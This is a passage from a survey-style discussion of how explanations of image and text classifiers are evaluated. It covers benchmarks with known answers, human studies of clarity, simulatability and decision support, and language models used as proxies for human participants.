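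A metric that works on cartoon birds may still fail on photographs. Unlike ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues' networks were trained on birds with missing parts, so FunnyBirds avoids the problem that makes deletion tests hard to trust on natural images. Its birds are also built from separate parts combined at random. On real birds, black wings often come with a black tail, and a colour or texture is harder to remove cleanly than a beak.

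Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic images, with real backgrounds and textured parts, and found that their results barely changed because the networks learnt to ignore the additions. They still recommend testing on natural images. A bad result on FunnyBirds is more informative than a good one, since a method that can't identify the parts a model used in such simple images is unlikely to do so in harder ones. But the ProtoPNet case shows that evaluators must first rule out an error in the benchmark.

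Another test with a known answer is to alter a photograph in a place that shouldn't matter. A good prototype model should still give the same prediction for the same reasons. Janusz and colleagues report a benchmark of this kind in which the measures give sharply conflicting results. InfoDisent kept its prototypes in place far better than any other model, with a location change of 0.37 when every other model scored above 11, but its accuracy also fell the most, from 83.66% to 67.21%. ProtoQuant's transformer version lost only 0.35 points of accuracy, but its location change was 20.30, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to imprecise methods for displaying prototypes.

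An evaluator can also add an artificial cue to real photographs, such as a date stamp on most training images of one species. If accuracy on that species drops sharply when the stamp is removed, the classifier relied on the stamp, and a faithful explanation must include it. This test keeps the complexity of natural images, but it gives a known answer only for the stamp, which is likely to be easier to detect than a natural feature such as a red eye.

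## Studies with people: whether the metrics predict understanding

Even if a metric passes every test with a known answer, people may not understand the explanations it scores highly. Testing this requires experiments with people, in which researchers have measured three outcomes: how clear participants find an explanation, how well they predict the model's answers (called the model's simulatability), and how well they do a task with the model's help.

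Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on another. Suppose a birdwatcher learns that a classifier answers "species A" whenever the background is dark. She can predict its answers, but she is no better at recognising species A. Another birdwatcher might find the explanation "red eye" clear but still predict the classifier's answers badly.

### Rating concepts for clarity

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 anonymous volunteers to rate concepts from 1 (least interpretable) to 5 (most interpretable). They drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer of FaCT and 100 from a late layer, plus 30 ordinary B-cos channels from each depth. Every question showed the ten images that most activated the concept or channel. The B-cos channels always came with maps of the pixels responsible for the activation. FaCT's concepts appeared in two versions, with and without maps, and no volunteer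 saw both for the same concept.

The volunteers found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels at both depths, in line with the C²-scores. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average and made less difference to late-layer ones. A concept for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points. That gain is plausible, because ten photographs that share only a curve seem unrelated until a map highlights it.

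The half-point gain may be too high, though. The published comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps, and each version of a concept had only about four raters. Some concepts fell below 2.5 partly because they happened to get harsh raters, and a second group would tend to rate those concepts higher even without maps. Suppose the average of four ratings has an error variance of 0.25, while the true clarity of concepts has a variance of 0.75. A concept that scored 1.5 points below the overall mean would then gain, on average,

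1.5 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) ≈ 0.38 points

from a second rating of the same images. The late-layer concepts went through the same selection and gained less, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Comparing all 200 concepts with and without maps would avoid the problem.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared each volunteer's ratings of late-layer concepts with the C²-scores. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. If the score were unrelated to clarity, about half of the correlations should have been negative. These correlations are the most direct evidence that a consistency metric for concepts agrees with human judgement, although Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the study to test it.

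But a high rating doesn't show that the volunteer understood the concept. One person might give a concept 5 because all ten images seem to show helmets, and another because they all seem to show cyclists. In a stricter study, people would name the concept and then predict which new photographs activate it. Ratings of single concepts also can't show whether people could follow a prediction that combines 20 of them.

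### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, directly measured how well 1,150 participants recruited online could predict a classifier's answers. Participants first studied example images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps that explained those answers. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without any explanation. An explanation at this stage could have given the answer away. For example, a heat map over a dog's head suggests that the classifier answered "dog".

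The score divides accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them:

utility = P(correct prediction after training with explanations) / P(correct prediction after training without them)

Colin and colleagues measured this at three points in the participants' training and combined the results. In the first task, the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. People who trained without explanations predicted its answers correctly 61.6% of the time on average, compared with 82.5% for those who had Grad-CAM heat maps, which gives a utility of 1.34. The second task used a leaf classification problem that is hard for non-experts, and the third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions that were unrelated to the classifier.

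| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method on images of huskies and wolves and the least useful on ImageNet, where no method was more useful than no explanation. So a single score for how understandable Grad-CAM is would be misleading.

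Colin and colleagues conclude that none of the faithfulness metrics they examined seems to predict whether or when a method will be useful. Measures of how complex a heat map is, or how hard it is to tell what feature it points to, predicted failures better. This is a serious warning for anyone who reports only a deletion curve, but it doesn't prove that faithfulness metrics are unrelated to usefulness. Each task compares only six methods, and a correlation across six points must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. On ImageNet, the explanations gave no benefit that a metric could have predicted.

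These results are for heat maps, which were enough to reveal that a classifier relied on the snow. Concept explanations might help more with the ImageNet mistakes, but this experiment didn't include them. Colin and colleagues describe another experiment that did, in which people had to identify the features that biased a classifier of synthetic images. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations (which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer) helped people do better than no explanation.

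### Can people spot a wrong prediction?

In a study of nearly 1,000 people, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM help people decide when to trust a model. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had studied a similar question by showing people a model's prediction and its explanation, then asking whether the prediction was correct. This format is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what one has just read. Kim and colleagues used the format in one task to measure that bias, and participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

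In the main task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants couldn't use their own knowledge. Participants were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some useful information, but not enough to rely on.

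Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image, and their ratings differed from the models' similarity scores. This fits the FunnyBirds result that only about half of ProtoPNet's matches touched the same kind of part in both images. ProtoPNet still had a high repaired score for ranking parts on that benchmark, so a prototype model can do well on a faithfulness test even when people don't see the similarities it relies on.

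Davoodi and colleagues criticize these experiments because people are unreliable when they have to rate a vague idea such as similarity on a fine-grained scale. They also object that Kim and colleagues sorted the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, whereas many prototype models compare an image with all their prototypes at once and use those values to decide. Participants may therefore have judged a simplified version of the explanation. This weakens any comparison between ProtoPNet and the other methods, though people would not necessarily have done better with the full version.

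ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are interpretable in the sense that somebody could follow every step, but the full explanations were too much for participants in Kim and colleagues' pilot studies, so the researchers simplified them. A ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with source images, heat maps, similarity scores and weights. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, so in the simplified version participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

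Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and wanted one without them to be 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate before they would switch. VisCoIN's accuracy loss on birds is much smaller, at about one point. But explanations of wrong answers often convinced the participants, so their preference is weak evidence that the explanations are worth the lost accuracy.

### Making decisions with a concept bottleneck model

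The best evidence on built-in concepts comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). Earlier experiments were small. The paper describes one by Das and colleagues (2023), with 15 people per condition, in which concept explanations improved people's play in two games, and another by Furby and colleagues (2025), with 13 per condition, in which editing a bottleneck model's concepts seemed to help people play Blackjack. Furby and colleagues also tested dermatology experts, but had no group that worked unaided, so we can't tell how much the model helped the experts.

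Bogani and colleagues recruited 705 participants for two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. The table gives the percentage of items that participants classified correctly at each of four levels of support.

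| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Predicted class and concepts that users can change | 83 | 83 |

*Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) uses the term "complementary team performance" for cases where a person and a model do better together than either does alone. The 83% on sparrows looks like an example, since the model alone scored 80% and unaided people scored 73%, though the margin over the model is small.

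It is less clear that the concepts caused the improvement. For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted class. The experiment therefore can't show that concepts added anything for the average user.

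Bogani and colleagues report a clearer advantage for people who used the concepts. About a third of those who could change concept values never did. Without them, accuracy on sparrows in that group rises to 86%, which is only just significantly higher than 79% (p = 0.049). The people who remain may have been more motivated, and the comparison group still includes its less motivated members. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. That supports their interpretation, but effort could matter more in an unfamiliar task such as telling sparrows apart.

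One result suggests that seeing concepts can protect people from a model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of the time for those who saw only its answer. This difference was also only just statistically significant.

Real users corrected only 33% of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 22% for emails, and they also changed 5% and 9% of the values that were already right. A simulated intervention curve that ends with every concept corrected therefore represents a much more diligent user than most of these participants. Evaluators should expect partial corrections, which can make some models' predictions worse.

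Bogani and colleagues advise using such models when the task is hard for the user and the concepts are easy to recognise. This advice is sensible, but their two studies differed in task difficulty, in how easy the concepts were to recognise, and in the use of text or photographs, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Conditions in the sparrow study also favoured the concepts, because the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the species-level labels by hand.

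Bogani and colleagues also limited each model to six concepts, citing a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as a reason to think that people find models with many concepts impractical. Six concepts were enough to separate two sparrow species, but VisCoIN classified only 42% of photographs correctly across 200 species when it kept its eight most active concepts. We don't yet know whether people could use the longer explanations that such a task needs, and Bogani and colleagues list tasks with more than two classes as future work.

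### A language model in place of the person

Early studies of simulatability, such as that of Lage and colleagues (2019), relied on people in controlled experiments. Comparing many explanation methods in this way would need too many participants for most research budgets. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, therefore replaced the person with a language model, in an experiment with three phases:

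1. The language model reads a description of the task, such as working out someone's profession from a short biography. It may also get a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without any explanation.

The score is the share of answers that the language model predicts correctly. Most of the concepts came from the hidden layers of text classifiers that other researchers' methods had to explain after training. The language model received each concept as a list of the words that activated it most. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars.

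Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Two methods that compress the features into as few directions as possible ranked below giving no explanation. Three language models produced similar rankings. Methods tended to rank higher if they scored well on faithfulness metrics and lower if their explanations were more complex.

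The link to faithfulness seems to contradict Colin and colleagues, but the studies differ in the kind of data, the kind of explanation and, most importantly, who does the predicting. Both compare only a few methods. They agree that complexity makes explanations less useful.

When the language model was given the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself without using the explanations, so they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations then clearly helped.

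A follow-up in September 2026 found problems with both versions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with other language models and more kinds of explanation. The test texts were half ones that the classifier had got right and half ones that it had got wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Yet on several data sets, language models scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the class names. Even if they matched every correct answer, a score of 0.7 means that they also matched 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

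0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

They presumably found the same texts misleading. A language model can therefore score highly on this test without having learnt anything about the classifier.

In one comparison, one method's concept for "dentist" was a list of words about dentistry, while another's was a list about professors and scholarship. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on that group of professions. Explanations made the clearest difference on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models could not do the task well on their own.

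Hiding the class names created another shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless method that used the class names as concepts, so the explanation for "Class_0" was "surgeon". It beat every other concept method because its explanations revealed to the language model what the labels stood for. This is like using species scores as a bird classifier's concepts. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden names, and using more examples of the classifier's mistakes.

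The language models in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. More capable models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at doing the task without explanations.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, ConSim is a functionally grounded proxy for a human-grounded test, because no people take part. Poché and colleagues cite work in which language models' results correlated with people's, but they accept that this doesn't prove people would rank these methods in the same order. A language model can also read a long list of concepts without getting tired or bored, while the experiments with prototype trees suggest that people struggle most with long lists. ConSim is best suited to screening many methods and picking a few for a study with people.

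People use shortcuts of this kind too, so Kim and colleagues hid class names and used bird species to guard against them. Any experiment on simulatability also needs a group that sees no explanation, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether participants predicted the classifier's answers or just recognised the bird.

### Approval and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers must not use human approval to judge whether an explanation is faithful. For example, a birdwatcher may approve of the explanation "red eye" because a red eye is a good reason to name the species, even if the network didn't use it.

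Colin and colleagues accept this point but still argue for tests with people. An explanation that listed every coefficient in the network would be completely faithful but useless to any reader. The two positions are compatible because faithfulness concerns the explanation's relationship to the model, while understanding concerns its relationship to a reader. Researchers can therefore test faithfulness by changing the model's activations or input, but no computation on the model can measure understanding.

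Prediction tests fall somewhere between the two, since the participant's answer is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of the explanation. Suppose a classifier relies on dark foliage but its explanation is "red eye", and 90 of 100 test photographs contain both features or neither. A participant who believes the explanation will correctly predict the classifier's answer on 90 of them, which looks like success. If the researcher instead chooses 100 photographs, half of which contain only one of the features, the same participant will get only 50 right. A prediction test can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation, but only with images on which the false reason and the true one lead to different answers.

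A poor result is harder to interpret. Participants may fail because the explanation is wrong, or because it is right and they couldn't follow it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an explanation that made a wrong prediction look convincing may have accurately described a model that had plausible evidence for the wrong species. This is a reason to test faithfulness first, without people, and then test understanding only with explanations that passed.

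People are the right judges of whether a photograph shows a red eye, because "red eye" means what people use it to mean. Their labels can therefore show that a concept is named correctly, but not that the classifier relied on that concept when it chose the species.
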